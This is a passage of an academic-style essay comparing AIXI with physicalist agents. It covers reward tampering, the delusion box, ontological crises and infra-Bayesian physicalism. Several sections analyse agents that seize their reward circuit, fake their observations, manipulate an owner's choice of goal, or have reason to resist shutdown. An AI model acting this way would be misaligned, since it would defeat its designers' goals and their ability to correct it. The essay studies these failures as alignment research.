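AIXI does not need such a link because its goal is to maximize the rewards in its percepts. Bensinger calls this "preference solipsism", since everything the agent ultimately values is a state of itself. This solipsism does not extend to facts. AIXI's leading programs may well model a laboratory and the people who decide on its rewards, but those people affect its choices only through the rewards they send.

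Suppose a researcher presses a button to reward AIXI for scientific discoveries. AIXI may learn first that discoveries bring rewards, then that button presses do, and eventually that a voltage in one circuit does. Controlling the circuit is more reliable than pleasing the researcher, so a sufficiently capable AIXI would do that instead. AIXI's formula maximizes reward, not the discoveries the researcher wanted. Bensinger points out that seizing the reward circuit would therefore not be a mistake by AIXI's own standard, whereas dropping an anvil on its own processor would be.

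Phenomenalism does not lead to values like these. Mill was a phenomenalist, but he was also a utilitarian who held that everyone's happiness counts, and a realist could care only about their own pleasure. So the problem with AIXI's goal does not come from a theory of what physical objects are.

### The delusion box

In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, examined what happens when an agent can control its own input. They imagined a "delusion box" that sits between the world and the agent's sensors. If oᵉ is the observation that the world produces, the agent receives

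o = d(oᵉ),

where d is a program that the agent itself writes, as part of its action. At first d changes nothing. Ring and Orseau compared four agents, which differ in what they value and in how they weigh the future.

| Agent | What it values | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward in each observation | Sets every reward to 1, the maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that meet a fixed goal, the sooner the better | Writes the shortest series of observations that meets the goal |
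| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next input | Replaces its input with a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many environments as possible | Does not use it constantly |

The first agent doesn't need to be certain that the box exists. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and let r be the average reward it expects per step if the box exists and the agent leaves it alone. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most Pr + (1 − P), which assumes full reward if there is no box. So the agent will use the box if P exceeds 1/(2 − r), and may use it at a lower P. That threshold is about 67 per cent if r is 0.5 and about 91 per cent if r is 0.9.

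This agent can falsify the reward and leave the rest of the picture alone, so it still sees the world. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to overwrite the observations themselves, which blinds them. The knowledge-seeking agent has no use for a sequence that it wrote, because it learns nothing from it about the world behind the box. (Ring and Orseau offer informal arguments here and not theorems, and their argument about the knowledge-seeker concerns a version that already knows its environment.)

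They then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the reinforcement-learning agent's best policy becomes identical to that of an agent whose only goal is to keep its code intact. The box supplies the maximum reward for as long as the reinforcement-learning agent survives, so it only needs to survive.

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best design for a general intelligence. But such an agent would not help anyone who wants diamonds, because it would study a diamond mine only while there was something to learn from it. It would also have no reason to spare Ann if burning her hand were informative. The agent avoids the box because of what it happens to value, but it still values only a property of its own history.

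Simple robots have already found shortcuts of this kind. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) describes a robotic gripper from 2017 that learned to position itself between the camera and an object so that it appeared to have grasped the object.

### Where the reward comes from

A designer could object that a reward is only a message. The researcher sends a high number to indicate that something about the world is good, and a clever agent should be able to work out what that is. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) reply in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that such an agent "can never disambiguate the message from the referent".

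A short article in The Conversation, *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, explains this with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the box, and the agent receives the number as its reward. Two hypotheses fit everything that has happened so far, namely that the reward equals the number on the box or that it equals the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by holding a card with a different number in front of the box. The reward will match the card, which refutes the first hypothesis, and from then on the agent will try to maximize the number the camera sees.

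These two hypotheses make different predictions, unlike the programs with and without the distant ship. The agent ends up believing the true one, since its reward does arrive through the camera. Even a phenomenalist like Pelczar can distinguish the two hypotheses, because a person standing beside the camera could see the box behind the card. Making the agent's hypotheses more realist would not help, because the agent already understands the situation correctly.

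Cohen calls the first hypothesis distal and the second proximal, after the philosophical problem of distal content. An example of the problem is explaining why a thought is about a cow and not about the image of the cow on the retina, when the two normally occur together. In an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen lists the assumptions behind the argument. The agent has to form hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would. It has to plan rationally under uncertainty, which includes running experiments when they are worthwhile. The distal hypothesis must not start out far more plausible than the proximal one, the agent must lose little by experimenting, and it must be able to gain lasting control of the signal. Cohen does not think all of these are inevitable, and has designed an agent that violates the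 second assumption.

Whether the third assumption holds depends heavily on the task. Suppose the distal hypothesis is 5 bits shorter, so the odds in its favour are 32 to 1, and the agent has 1,000 steps left and is receiving 0.5 reward per step. If the proximal hypothesis is right, a card with a 1 on it would raise the agent's total by about 500, so the expected gain from trying the card is about 500/33, or 15. The agent would lose at most 1 by testing the card for one step, so it should try it. For a chess program, however, "I get a reward when I win" is much simpler than a hypothesis about a planet with a computer on it that scores the game. If the gap is 1,000 bits, no experiment is worth a move. Cohen expects the argument to fail for chess programs.

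The interviewers suggest holding up cards during training and telling the agent that those rewards do not count. But someone would have to send that message, perhaps by pressing a button. The proximal hypothesis then becomes "the number the camera sees, unless somebody has pressed the button", which fits all the data and is only a little longer. Cohen thinks enough such complications might make the proximal hypothesis too complex for the agent to consider, and would like somebody to investigate.

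### Utilities for whole histories

A goal can depend on more than a sum of rewards. *Universal agents and utility functions* proposes replacing AIXI's rewards with a utility function that assigns a value to every possible history of actions and percepts. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, work this out rigorously. Their version of AIXI follows the policy with the highest expected value of

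u(a₁e₁a₂e₂…),

where u is any continuous function of the history. Continuity means, roughly, that the distant future can make only a small difference to the total. Without it there may be no best policy. If the first press of a button pays 1 − 1/t when it comes at step t, the agent should certainly press it at some point, but waiting one more step is always better than pressing now.

The designer also has to decide how to value the missing part of AIXI's probabilities, which Martin and colleagues treated as the probability of death. Wyeth and Hutter suggest that treating it as ignorance is just as natural, and they explore a cautious rule that assigns it the value of the worst possible continuation. If the lowest reward is zero, both interpretations give the same value, because the worst continuation is an endless run of zero rewards.

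They can disagree otherwise. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 pays a reward of 1, and action 2 pays 2 but has an even chance of ending the history before it pays. A reward at step t counts for 2^(−t) of its face value. Always choosing action 1 is worth 1. If the missing part is death, always choosing action 2 is worth

Σ 2^(−t) · 2^(−t) · 2 = 2/3,

so the agent should choose action 1. If the missing part is ignorance, the worst continuation is a run of 1s, since no lower reward exists in this example. That adds another 2/3, which brings the total to 4/3, and the agent should choose action 2.

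Neither reading gives the agent a goal about diamonds. The function u depends only on actions and percepts, so two programs that produce the same history always get the same utility, whatever else they compute. Alex Mennen noted this limitation of history-based utilities in 2012, in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*. A designer could give a low utility to histories in which the agent seems to tamper with its camera, but this rule would have to be perfect, because the agent would exploit any gap in it.

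### Utilities for what a program computes

Mennen's alternative is to apply the utility function to the program itself. A program q and the agent's actions together determine everything that happens in the computed world, including events that no camera records. The agent then chooses its actions to maximize

Σ U(q, a₁a₂…) · 2^(−ℓ(q)),

where the sum runs over the programs that fit the history. An agent that values diamonds in q has nothing to gain from a card in front of its camera, because the card does not add any diamonds to the computed world.

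U must have an upper limit, or the sum may not converge. A program of a few hundred bits can describe a world with more than 2^1000 diamonds, and such worlds could outweigh all the others combined. Mennen assumes a limit and says that U then only has to compute what happens in a program and how desirable it is. Most of the difficulty is in that step, because the programs' states aren't labelled.

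Bill Hibbard made a related proposal in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). The agent learns a model of its environment from its actions and observations. Its designers describe the things they care about, and the agent looks for objects in the model that match the description. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard supports this by introspection. He says people judge how things are going by their model of the world, which they built from observations, rather than by what they are currently observing. He expects that such an agent might experiment with a delusion box but would not live in it.

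Hibbard acknowledges in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that the proposal depends on an accurate model. He argues that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems than delusion, just as a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may get shot using it. This is a good answer for models that predict badly, but percept-equivalent programs may contain different objects even though they are equally accurate by every test the agent can carry out.

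### When the model changes

Even if the designers write a description that fits the agent's first model, the agent may later find a better model. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes an agent that has learned classical physics and must keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its designers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model that has no atoms among its basic objects, the goal no longer refers to anything in the model. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things and states that a model contains. AIXI never has one, because its goal is defined in terms of percepts, and the set of possible percepts stays the same whatever it learns. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people who build agents want changes in the world, and a reward signal only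 stands in for those changes.

He suggests translating the goal from the old model into the new one. Suppose U gives a utility to each state of the old model, and φ maps each new state to a probability distribution over old ones. The expected value of U under φ then gives a utility to each new state. To find φ, a computer searches for maps in both directions that make the two models simulate each other as closely as possible. An action should have nearly the same result whether one predicts it directly in the new model or by way of the old one, and matching states should look alike to the agent.

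De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five positions. In the best of ten searches, each end of the new corridor matched the same end of the old one, so the agent still wants to stand at the right end. The new middle position matched the two old inner positions about equally, with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496.

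The goal carried over because the right-hand end differs from every other position. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second position from the left, the same map would have given the new second position a utility of 1 and the middle position a utility of 0.503. Nobody chose the value 0.503, and it is hard to say whether it is right. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It covers only models with a finite number of states, and it takes too much computation for large ones.

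Finding diamonds in an arbitrary program resembles the phenomenalist's translation in reverse. Lewis started with "there is a table" and looked for the experiences that would follow. The designer starts with a program that already computes the percepts and has to work back to the diamonds. As with the colour of the wall, different programs might store diamonds in very different ways, so the designer needs a rule that covers programs nobody has seen. Lewis similarly lacked a rule for continuing his list of conditionals.

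The designer's task is easier than Lewis's in one respect. Lewis wanted statements about experience that mean the same as statements about objects, so a single counterexample refuted his account. A rule for finding diamonds only has to work well on the programs that have most of the weight, and it can refer to atoms and crystals without circularity. If it misidentifies diamonds in a program with a thousandth of the weight, the agent's estimate will be slightly wrong.

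Defining a diamond by percepts, for instance as anything that makes a diamond tester beep, would avoid the search. But the agent could then make the tester beep with something that isn't a diamond.

### Ten diamonds or none

Even if the designers have a perfect rule for finding diamonds, the agent may lack the information to use it, as Yudkowsky's ship example illustrates. The agent can put a machine on a ship, where it will make 10 diamonds once the ship is too far away to affect any future percept, or keep the machine at home, where it will make 5. Two percept-equivalent programs fit the agent's history. One is 100 bits long and keeps computing the ship. The other is 102 bits long and deletes the ship when it passes out of reach, before the machine has made any diamonds.

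The shorter program has 2^2 = 4 times the weight of the longer one, so it has 80 per cent of their combined weight. After a launch, the shorter program contains 10 diamonds and the longer one contains none. The expected number of diamonds is 0.8 × 10 = 8, which is more than 5, so the agent should launch. The odds stay at 4 to 1 however long the agent waits.

Now suppose the designers had chosen a reference machine on which the lengths are the other way round.

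| | First machine | Second machine |
|---|---|---|
| Program that keeps the ship | 100 bits | 102 bits |
| Program that deletes the ship | 102 bits | 100 bits |
| Probability that the ship persists | 80 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Expected diamonds from launching | 8 | 2 |
| Diamonds from staying at home | 5 | 5 |
| Better choice | Launch | Stay |

Both agents predict the same percepts with the same probabilities but make opposite choices. No data can show which machine was the better choice.

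AIXI has a milder version of this problem. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that the choice of machine can affect AIXI's behaviour indefinitely, because an agent with a bad prior may never try the actions that would reveal its error. Extra exploration helps AIXI because there is evidence for it to find, but it would not help the agent with the ship.

The odds also play a role that looks more like valuing than believing. An agent that gives the ship a 20 per cent chance of persisting and values each diamond on board at 4 expects 0.2 × 10 × 4 = 8 from a launch. An agent that gives it an 80 per cent chance and values each diamond at 1 expects the same. If both value each diamond at home at 1, they will make the same choice, and no future percept will show which is more accurate about the ship. One could therefore describe the ratio of 4 to 1 as how much the agent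 cares about each kind of world.

A realist will reply that the second machine is contrived. On an ordinary machine, the rule that deletes the ship might take 30 extra bits, as in the earlier example, and the expected number of diamonds would then differ from 10 by about a hundred-millionth. This reply is good where well-tested laws determine what exists, but weaker where people disagree about what to count.

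### A dose of medicine

Ann and Ben are in hospital, and the agent has one dose of a painkiller. It would relieve 10 units of pain in Ann, if she feels any, or 5 units in Ben. One program, 100 bits long, computes both patients' nerves. Another, 102 bits long, computes Ben's nerves but, for Ann, only her words and movements. Both programs predict that Ann will stop wincing and say thank you if she gets the dose. By the same calculation as before, the expected relief for Ann is 8 units, so she should get the dose. If the program lengths were reversed, it would be 2 units, and Ben should get the dose.

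(The bit counts are only for illustration, since an agent that can use a brain scanner would probably favour the first program by much more.)

But the utility function also has to pick out pain, which is harder than picking out diamonds. Chemists agree on how the carbon atoms in a diamond are arranged, but philosophers disagree about which nerve activity is pain, and about whether any program that makes Ann wince in the right circumstances would contain pain. Two designers could understand every line of the same program, and one could still assign Ann 10 units of pain while the other assigned her none.

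A designer who followed the early Ayer would count Ann's behaviour as pain. Both programs then contain 10 units, and the choice of machine makes no difference. A goal that depends only on what the agent could observe is unaffected by the odds between percept-equivalent programs. But a designer who adopts such a goal must accept that a perfect imitation of suffering counts as suffering, and that an agent that controls its camera may produce only the appearance of relief.

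### Do agents need goals of this kind?

For many purposes, agents don't need to value anything beyond their percepts. *Agents over Cartesian world models* classifies agents by what they value, which may be states of the environment, their own internal states or their own acts. One of its examples is a question-answering agent that values giving particular answers to particular questions. A mining company can ignore diamonds that no one could ever observe, because every diamond it sells passes a camera sooner or later. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis goes further, holding that we can think of all goals as maximizing the expected sum of a signal the agent receives. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists this hypothesis among the field's implicit assumptions that researchers should reconsider. The ship example counts against the hypothesis, since a successful launch and a failed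 one can send back exactly the same signal.

Goals about percepts are therefore adequate when the designer cares only about what will be observable and the agent cannot interfere with the observations. A chess program meets both conditions. An agent with a robot body and a long time to plan could probably interfere with its observations.

The agent could also learn its goals. Its designers might show it a thousand diamonds and a thousand pieces of glass and let it find the states in its leading program that distinguish them. Researchers used labelled examples in a similar way to find the board inside a network trained on Othello. The resulting rule would apply even to diamonds that no one will see, because it refers to states of the program. So learning could supply the missing rule of interpretation, at least for things people can label. It could not change the odds between the program with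 the ship and the program without it. Cohen's difficulty would also remain, because the examples would fit "whatever the trainers call a diamond" as well as they fit "diamond".

*Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, by Stuart Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, analyses further problems that arise when an agent pursues its goal while still learning what the goal is. For example, suppose a robot has to ask its owner whether to collect diamonds or gravel. Gravel is easier to find, so the robot might do better, by its own measure, if it could influence the owner to choose gravel.

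People care about things they will never observe, even though all their evidence comes through their senses. Parents, for example, want their children to be happy after they themselves die. De Blanc notes that people have also been through ontological crises, and suggests studying how they reinterpret their values. For example, people who learned that heat is molecular motion still wanted warm houses.

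Human goals may come from a fairly crude process. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes an imaginary planner called DEDRA, whose desires attach to parts of her model of the world. A demon can see how strongly she desires a situation and what reward signal follows. If her desire was 10 and the signal is −5, the demon edits her desires to reduce the gap. It understands nothing about the world or what the desires mean, so it uses simple rules, such as adjusting her desire for whatever she is thinking about at the time. A process like this could make someone desire soup itself, not only the signal that follows it, without anybody defining soup in terms of experience or finding it in an arbitrary program.

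The human case suggests that an agent can value things in the world without a complete rule of interpretation. It is less reassuring about what the agent will end up valuing, because a demon with such simple rules could just as easily attach DEDRA's desire to the signal, and some people do pursue pleasure above anything else. People can also usually tell what other people's goals refer to, because their models of the world have much in common. Designers can't rely on that similarity with programs drawn from AIXI's prior. This is one reason to consider agents whose hypotheses describe the physical world from the start and whose goals, or loss functions, apply directly to those descriptions.

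## Whether agents with physicalist hypotheses do better

AIXI has trouble locating its observer, modelling its own processor and valuing anything outside its input. This may be because its hypotheses only have to predict percepts, or because any agent that learns through its senses would have the same trouble. One way to find out is to compare AIXI with an agent whose hypotheses describe the physical world, including the agent itself. Difficulties that affect both agents are not objections to phenomenalism in particular.

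### Naturalized induction

Researchers call the search for such an agent naturalized induction. *Naturalized Induction* (Bensinger, 2020) describes it as an open problem. The aim is to find an algorithm that learns from data while treating itself, its data and its conclusions as made of the same physical things as everything else.

Bensinger also claims that any sufficiently smart AI will in practice have to be a physicalist. Such an AI has hypotheses about how its own computations reduce to physical processes, and its prior favours both simple universes and simple bridge hypotheses. Bensinger's reason is that a robot that doesn't connect its thinking with its hardware may learn that batteries run down without concluding that its reasoning will stop when they do.

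When something tastes sweet to the agent, Bensinger doesn't want it to conclude that the thing is sweet regardless of who tastes it. But he also wants the agent to avoid the opposite mistake, which AIXI makes, of treating the taste as something that no physical state fully explains.

Bensinger's physicalist still learns through its sensors, so it still needs some link between physics and what the sensors deliver.

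### Wei Dai's reply

Wei Dai, who had earlier proposed UDASSA, replied that decision theorists might already have solved the problem. Dai pointed out that mathematical facts have physical consequences. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem implies that a computer searching for a counterexample will never find one. The output of a decision procedure for a given input is also a mathematical fact. In Dai's updateless decision theory, an agent therefore works out what would follow, in all the universes it cares about, if its procedure gave output X for input Y. It then adopts the input-output rule with the best consequences.

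To do this, the agent has to know which physical systems carry out its procedure. But people face the same question about the computer that searches for counterexamples. Dai concluded that the agent doesn't need a bridge specific to agents and their experiences.

Another reader applied this to the anvil. The agent searches its model of the world for everything that depends on its output. Much less depends on that output once the anvil has fallen, so the agent can tell, without predicting any percept, that the anvil is bad for its goals.

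Yudkowsky answered that Dai's theory might deal with part of the problem, but it did not supply a prior over universes or explain how an agent recognizes its own computation inside one. In the version Yudkowsky knew, the agent also chose between rules for turning sensory inputs into actions, so the theory assumed from the start what counts as an input. He asked how the agent would adjust if it got a new sensor. Dai thought a separate device could convert whatever the sensors deliver into a fixed digital format.

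Dai also thought that reducing a problem to one that researchers must solve anyway counts as solving it. Bensinger replied that merging two problems is progress only if the merged problem is easier or we learn something from it. We did learn something in this case, because the reduction replaced a question about experience with the more general question of when a physical system carries out a given computation.

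### Hypotheses about physics and computation

In 2021 Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed a precise answer in a theory called infra-Bayesian physicalism. An infra-Bayesian agent has a set of probability distributions, rather than the single one a Bayesian agent has, and chooses the action with the best expected result in the worst case. For example, if it knows only that a coin's chance of heads is between 30 and 60 per cent, it values a ticket that pays 10 on heads at 3.

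Kosoy explains the advantage in an interview, AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. Suppose every second digit of a sequence follows a simple pattern, and none of the agent's hypotheses describes the digits in between. A Bayesian agent that treats those other digits as fair coin tosses may fail to learn even the simple pattern. An infra-Bayesian agent can assume nothing about them. An agent inside the world needs to be able to do this because it can't store a complete description of a world larger than itself.

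A physicalist hypothesis is about a state x of the physical universe and a list y of the results of all the programs under consideration. The agent may be uncertain about both, since it has not run every program. One hypothesis may describe x in terms of particles and another in terms of fields, but all hypotheses use the same programs.

Physical states often depend on the results of programs, as the display of a calculator does. Kosoy and Appel use this dependence to define which computations a universe runs. Their bridge transform takes a belief about y and x and adds a third item:

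(y, x) → (y, α, x).

Here α is a set of lists of results, including y, that the physical facts do not distinguish. Each list must be compatible with x. The universe runs a program if every list in α gives the same result for that program.

Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) illustrates this with 7 × 9. If one list in α gave the answer as 16 and another as 42, nothing in the physical universe could depend on the answer. Nobody could have worked it out on a calculator or in their head, or arranged 63 objects in seven rows of nine.

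The theory also allows for partial dependence. Suppose there is only one program, which prints 0 or 1, and the physical state is just whether a lamp is on. The universe runs the program if the lamp is on exactly when the program prints 1, but need not run it if the lamp is on whatever the program prints. Suppose instead the lamp has a 90 per cent chance of being on if the program prints 1, and a 30 per cent chance if it prints 0. The two distributions overlap by 30 percentage points for "on" and 10 for "off", so the bridge transform gives a probability of at most 40 per cent that the universe does not run the program.

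Under this definition, which computations a universe runs depends partly on what the agent knows. If the agent is certain that 2 + 2 = 4, every list it considers contains that result, so the universe counts as running 2 + 2 whatever happens in it. This is awkward for a theory meant to avoid giving the observer a special place. Kosoy and Appel suggest that the agent's knowledge is itself a physical fact about the agent's universe. This is reasonable, but they have not developed it into a theory.

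### Looking for one's own source code

The agent finds itself by looking for its own source code, G. For each history h of actions and percepts, it checks whether the universe runs G on h. If the universe runs G on a history that ends with a black percept, the agent can expect to receive that percept there. If the universe never runs G, the agent can more or less ignore the hypothesis, because its choices make no difference there.

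A physicalist hypothesis doesn't need an observer program. Hutter roughly estimated that picking out one person among all the stars and planets takes 111 bits, and the physicalist agent doesn't add those bits to the length of its hypotheses.

Kosoy illustrates the benefit with an example in which someone throws a towel over the camera and every pixel goes black. AIXI considers a hypothesis in which the laws of physics change whenever this happens. This hypothesis is only slightly longer than ordinary physics, because "every pixel is black" is a short description of a percept. The physicalist agent gives it far less weight, because describing the same condition in physical terms requires singling out one complicated object in the whole universe.

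This advantage is real but easy to exaggerate. If the rule takes 30 extra bits, AIXI gives it about a billionth of the weight it gives ordinary physics, and seeing one harmless towel is enough to refute it. The advantage matters more if many such short rules together have a lot of weight, or if the agent must make an irreversible decision before it has seen a towel.

The physicalist agent can also treat its own existence as evidence for a theory of how such agents come to exist. AIXI can learn how bacteria evolve, but it takes its own existence for granted.

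The anvil argument is much weaker against this agent. Once the anvil crushes the processor, nothing in the agent's model runs G there, and the arm stops because its movements depended on G's output. The agent has no reason to remove the processor to save power, because its choices affect the world only through things that depend on its code. Upgrades that change the code are harder to handle, and in 2021 Kosoy and Appel listed uncertainty about one's own source code as a subject for later research.

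To do this, a physicalist agent has to rely on a fixed definition of what it means to run a computation, the bridge transform. No percept could show the agent that this definition is wrong, whereas Cai, the agent on the grid of tiles, could test two bridge hypotheses by waiting for another colour.

### Giving value an object

The agent tries to minimize a loss L(y, α), which depends on the results of programs and on which programs the universe runs. The list of programs stays the same when the agent changes its theory of physics, so the change doesn't cause an ontological crisis. Kosoy and Appel considered defining the loss on physical states instead. But different hypotheses describe those states in different terms, so the agent would have to translate each description into a standard one, and this translation would be another bridge with similar problems.

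To build an agent that makes diamonds, the designers choose a theory of matter in which they can define a diamond, and write a program that computes histories of matter under that theory. The agent then counts the diamonds in those histories that the universe itself computes. A universe that fundamentally consists of quantum fields can still run a computation about carbon atoms, if what happens in the universe depends on the computation's results. The designers therefore don't have to identify diamonds separately in every possible hypothesis.

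Physicalist hypotheses still leave a choice of definition. A definition of diamonds by their hardness and chemistry and one by the arrangement of their atoms might pick out the same stones in our universe but different stones in another. Kosoy and Appel think there is no single right choice. In 2021 they also did not know how to apply the method to a theory of matter that involves chance.

The agent must nevertheless rely on its prior to decide whether the distant ship still exists, and Kosoy and Appel left the choice of prior open. If the designers want the agent to learn its loss from their messages, the agent also faces Cohen's problem of separating what they mean from the signals they send.

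### The monotonicity principle

In the 2021 theory, the bridge transform can establish that a universe runs a computation, but never that it doesn't. Kosoy and Appel designed it this way because a closer look at the world might reveal small-scale processes that run more programs. The agent prepares for the worst case, so it has to allow for those extra programs whenever running them would be bad.

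Kosoy gives the example of an agent without memory that can experience only a red room or a green room. Suppose, to add some numbers, that the designers assign a loss of −5 to the red room, which they consider pleasant, and a loss of 8 to the green room, which they consider painful. They assign a loss of 3 to a universe that contains both experiences and a loss of 0 to a universe that contains neither.

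| What the universe is known to run | Intended loss | Loss the agent acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Neither experience | 0 | 8 |
| The red room only | −5 | 3 |
| The green room only | 8 | 8 |
| Both experiences | 3 | 3 |

In the first row, the agent can't rule out that the universe also runs the green room, so it acts as though the loss were 8. In the second row, the worst possibility is that the universe also runs the green room, which gives a loss of 3. The loss in the last column never rises when the universe runs more, which is the monotonicity principle. The agent therefore treats an empty universe as no better than one that contains only pain. It also treats a universe with the pleasant experience as no worse when the painful one is added.

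For a selfish agent, the principle makes death the worst possible outcome, which gives it a reason to resist shutdown. An unselfish agent would see the destruction of everything it cares about as the worst possible outcome. Most people can imagine a life so painful that it would be better if nobody lived it, but this agent can't represent that preference.

Kosoy and Appel suggested several responses. Perhaps humans are not perfect physicalists, or perhaps the mathematics is wrong. People who think that some fates are worse than death might also be giving some probability to an afterlife. Another option was to accept the principle, which they thought might do little harm in practice because an agent would rarely have to choose between destroying everything and something worse. But they also described an agent that serves several people and creates a separate world for each. Such an agent might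 ignore terrible things that happen to Bob in Alice's world because Bob is doing well in his own. About a year later, Kosoy called the principle the strongest objection to the theory.

Ogren's version removes the principle by changing the bridge transform. The original transform keeps every possibility that is consistent with the hypothesis, including that the universe runs every program. Ogren's "conservative" transform starts with the possibilities in which the universe runs as little as the hypothesis allows, then adds what is needed to keep the result consistent. If nothing physical depends on either room, the agent can conclude that the universe runs neither experience and use the intended loss of 0.

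Kosoy and Appel considered a similar change in 2021 and expected it to interfere with learning. Suppose one hypothesis describes a chip only by its temperature, while a more detailed one also describes its voltages, which depend on the program for the green room. Under the original transform, the detailed hypothesis only narrows down what the agent already considered possible. Under the conservative transform, the agent may first conclude that the chip doesn't run the program and later have to reverse this.

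Ogren's revision appears to be the latest change to this part of the theory. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* extends the theory in another direction and calls the framework "still somewhat tentative".

### Which computation is Ann's pain?

Ogren describes the theory as a form of computationalism, on which something exists if the universe runs the right computation, whether in a brain or a supercomputer. An agent that wants to avoid pain therefore has a reason not to simulate a suffering person in detail while planning. It can use rough rules to predict that Ann would dislike a burn, without working out how each of her nerves would respond.

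But the designers still have to choose which computation counts as pain. If they choose a program whose only output is what Ann would say, a table of her answers would seem to be enough for the universe to run that program, since its contents depend on the program's results. If they choose a program whose output is the state of every nerve, the table is not enough. The first choice is close to Ayer's early view that Ann's pain consists in her behaviour, and the second is closer to the view that pain is nerve activity. The bridge transform works with either choice but gives no reason to prefer one.

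### What to expect before being copied

Searching a universe for one's own source code works well when the code runs in only one place. Suppose instead that each of the thousand rooms contains an identical robot. AIXI could give a black percept a probability of 4 per cent if its observer programs for the rooms were equally long. The physicalist agent knows that its code will receive a black percept in 40 rooms and something else in the other 960, but its hypothesis doesn't determine which of these robots it is.

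Müller thinks physics leaves a question unanswered here. In an example from *Algorithmic Idealism*, a dying patient has paid a company to scan their brain, which destroys it, and then simulate them on a computer. The patient asks a doctor, "Will I really wake up in the computer simulation?" The doctor replies that there is a human being now and there will be a simulation later, and that "this is all there is to know about the facts of the world."

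An experiment on many patients would not help, because every simulated patient would remember falling asleep in hospital and report having woken up. A theory could contain an extra rule, for instance that patients wake up only if the hospital room was below 30°C. One could then answer the question by checking the temperature, but no outside observer could ever test the rule.

Müller uses the name Restriction A for the general problem that physical theories do not always give joint predictions for what all agents will observe, and sometimes cannot. It can arise for a single agent, as with the patient, and it also arises for several agents in a quantum thought experiment with four observers, two of whom perform measurements on the other two. Under certain assumptions, including that influences don't travel faster than light, no single probability distribution can cover all four results. Müller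 accepts this for several agents and concludes that they don't always share one world. For a single agent, he thinks a theory should provide an answer.

The obvious way to assign probabilities to copies is to count them, so each of two copies might get a probability of one half. This is an additional assumption, and it fails for infinitely many copies, as it did for infinitely many rooms. If each copy is slightly less like the original than the one before, physics doesn't determine how quickly the probabilities should shrink.

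In *Realism about the external world* (McQueen and Müller 2026), McQueen argues for realism and Müller for idealism. On the usual view, a person is a pattern in one particular brain, and there is a further fact about where in the world that brain is. Müller denies this further fact and holds that a person is only the pattern. McQueen objects to Müller's general framework and to how it handles brains that form by chance. The paper includes Müller's replies and leaves readers to decide who is right.

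Müller's Solomonoff-style chances agree with ordinary physics in ordinary cases. An updated version of *Algorithmic Idealism* argues that success in those cases would be evidence for the theory's predictions about copying, including what an AI should believe when someone copies it. That support is weak, because another theory could make the same predictions about ordinary cases and different predictions about copying. The choice between the two theories would depend on which is simpler, as it did with the ship.

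The physicalist can agree with the doctor that nothing is left to know. Müller says this position treats "what should I expect?" as a practical question that sometimes has only a vague answer, like the question of whether viruses are alive. He objects that it leaves the patient without guidance. The objection is less serious for decisions than it seems, because an agent can decide what to do without predicting which copy it will be.

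Suppose a robot will have two copies, one in a red room and one in a green room. It must decide beforehand whether each copy will buy a ticket for 60 that pays 100 if that copy's room is red. The copy in the red room would gain 40 and the other would lose 60. If the robot cares about the copies' total wealth, which would fall by 20, it should refuse. If it cares only about the richer copy, it should buy. Kosoy and Appel's definition of a selfish agent uses the best-off copy, so their agent would buy the ticket at any price below 100. They call the definition somewhat arbitrary, but in this example the agent's decision depends on it.

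The physicalist therefore asks how much to care about each copy instead of what to expect. The answer is enough to choose a ticket, but a patient who wants to know what happens next won't learn it from that answer. Kosoy and Appel wondered whether a physicalist hypothesis might need an additional theory of which copy "I" will be.

### The two agents compared

The comparison supports the earlier conclusion that the mistake about the processor comes from placing the agent outside the world. The remaining difficulties also arise for agents that don't predict percepts. The table compares AIXI with an agent that uses infra-Bayesian physicalism. "Moved" means the difficulty returns in another form.

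| Difficulty | AIXI | Physicalist agent | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating the observer | Needs an observer program | Looks for its own source code | Solved for one copy, moved for several |
| Altered sensors | Can model a damaged camera | Can model a damaged camera | Unchanged |
| A damaged processor | Treats part of its own computation as outside the world | Treats its computation as part of the world | Solved, if it knows its own code |
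| Other minds | Can model Ann's nerves, but not settle whether she feels pain | Can ask whether the universe runs a computation that someone has labelled as pain | Moved to the choice of computation |
| Valuing things beyond percepts | Values only its rewards | Values computations, whether or not it observes them | Moved to the choice of program |
| Things no one could observe | Depends on the prior | Depends on the prior | Unchanged |

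The two agents are also less distinct than the table suggests. If a physicalist agent cares only about its own percepts, one can rewrite it as a Cartesian agent with an unusual prior. AIXI might learn to behave like this agent, since the Solomonoff prior gives some weight to every computable prior, but Kosoy and Appel point out that describing the unusual prior requires the physicalist's source code. If that code takes a million bits, AIXI may need about a million bits of evidence before it gives the physicalist prior much weight. Likewise, a physicalist agent initially gives very little weight to the hypothesis that its mind is outside the physical world, and would need a great deal of evidence to accept it.
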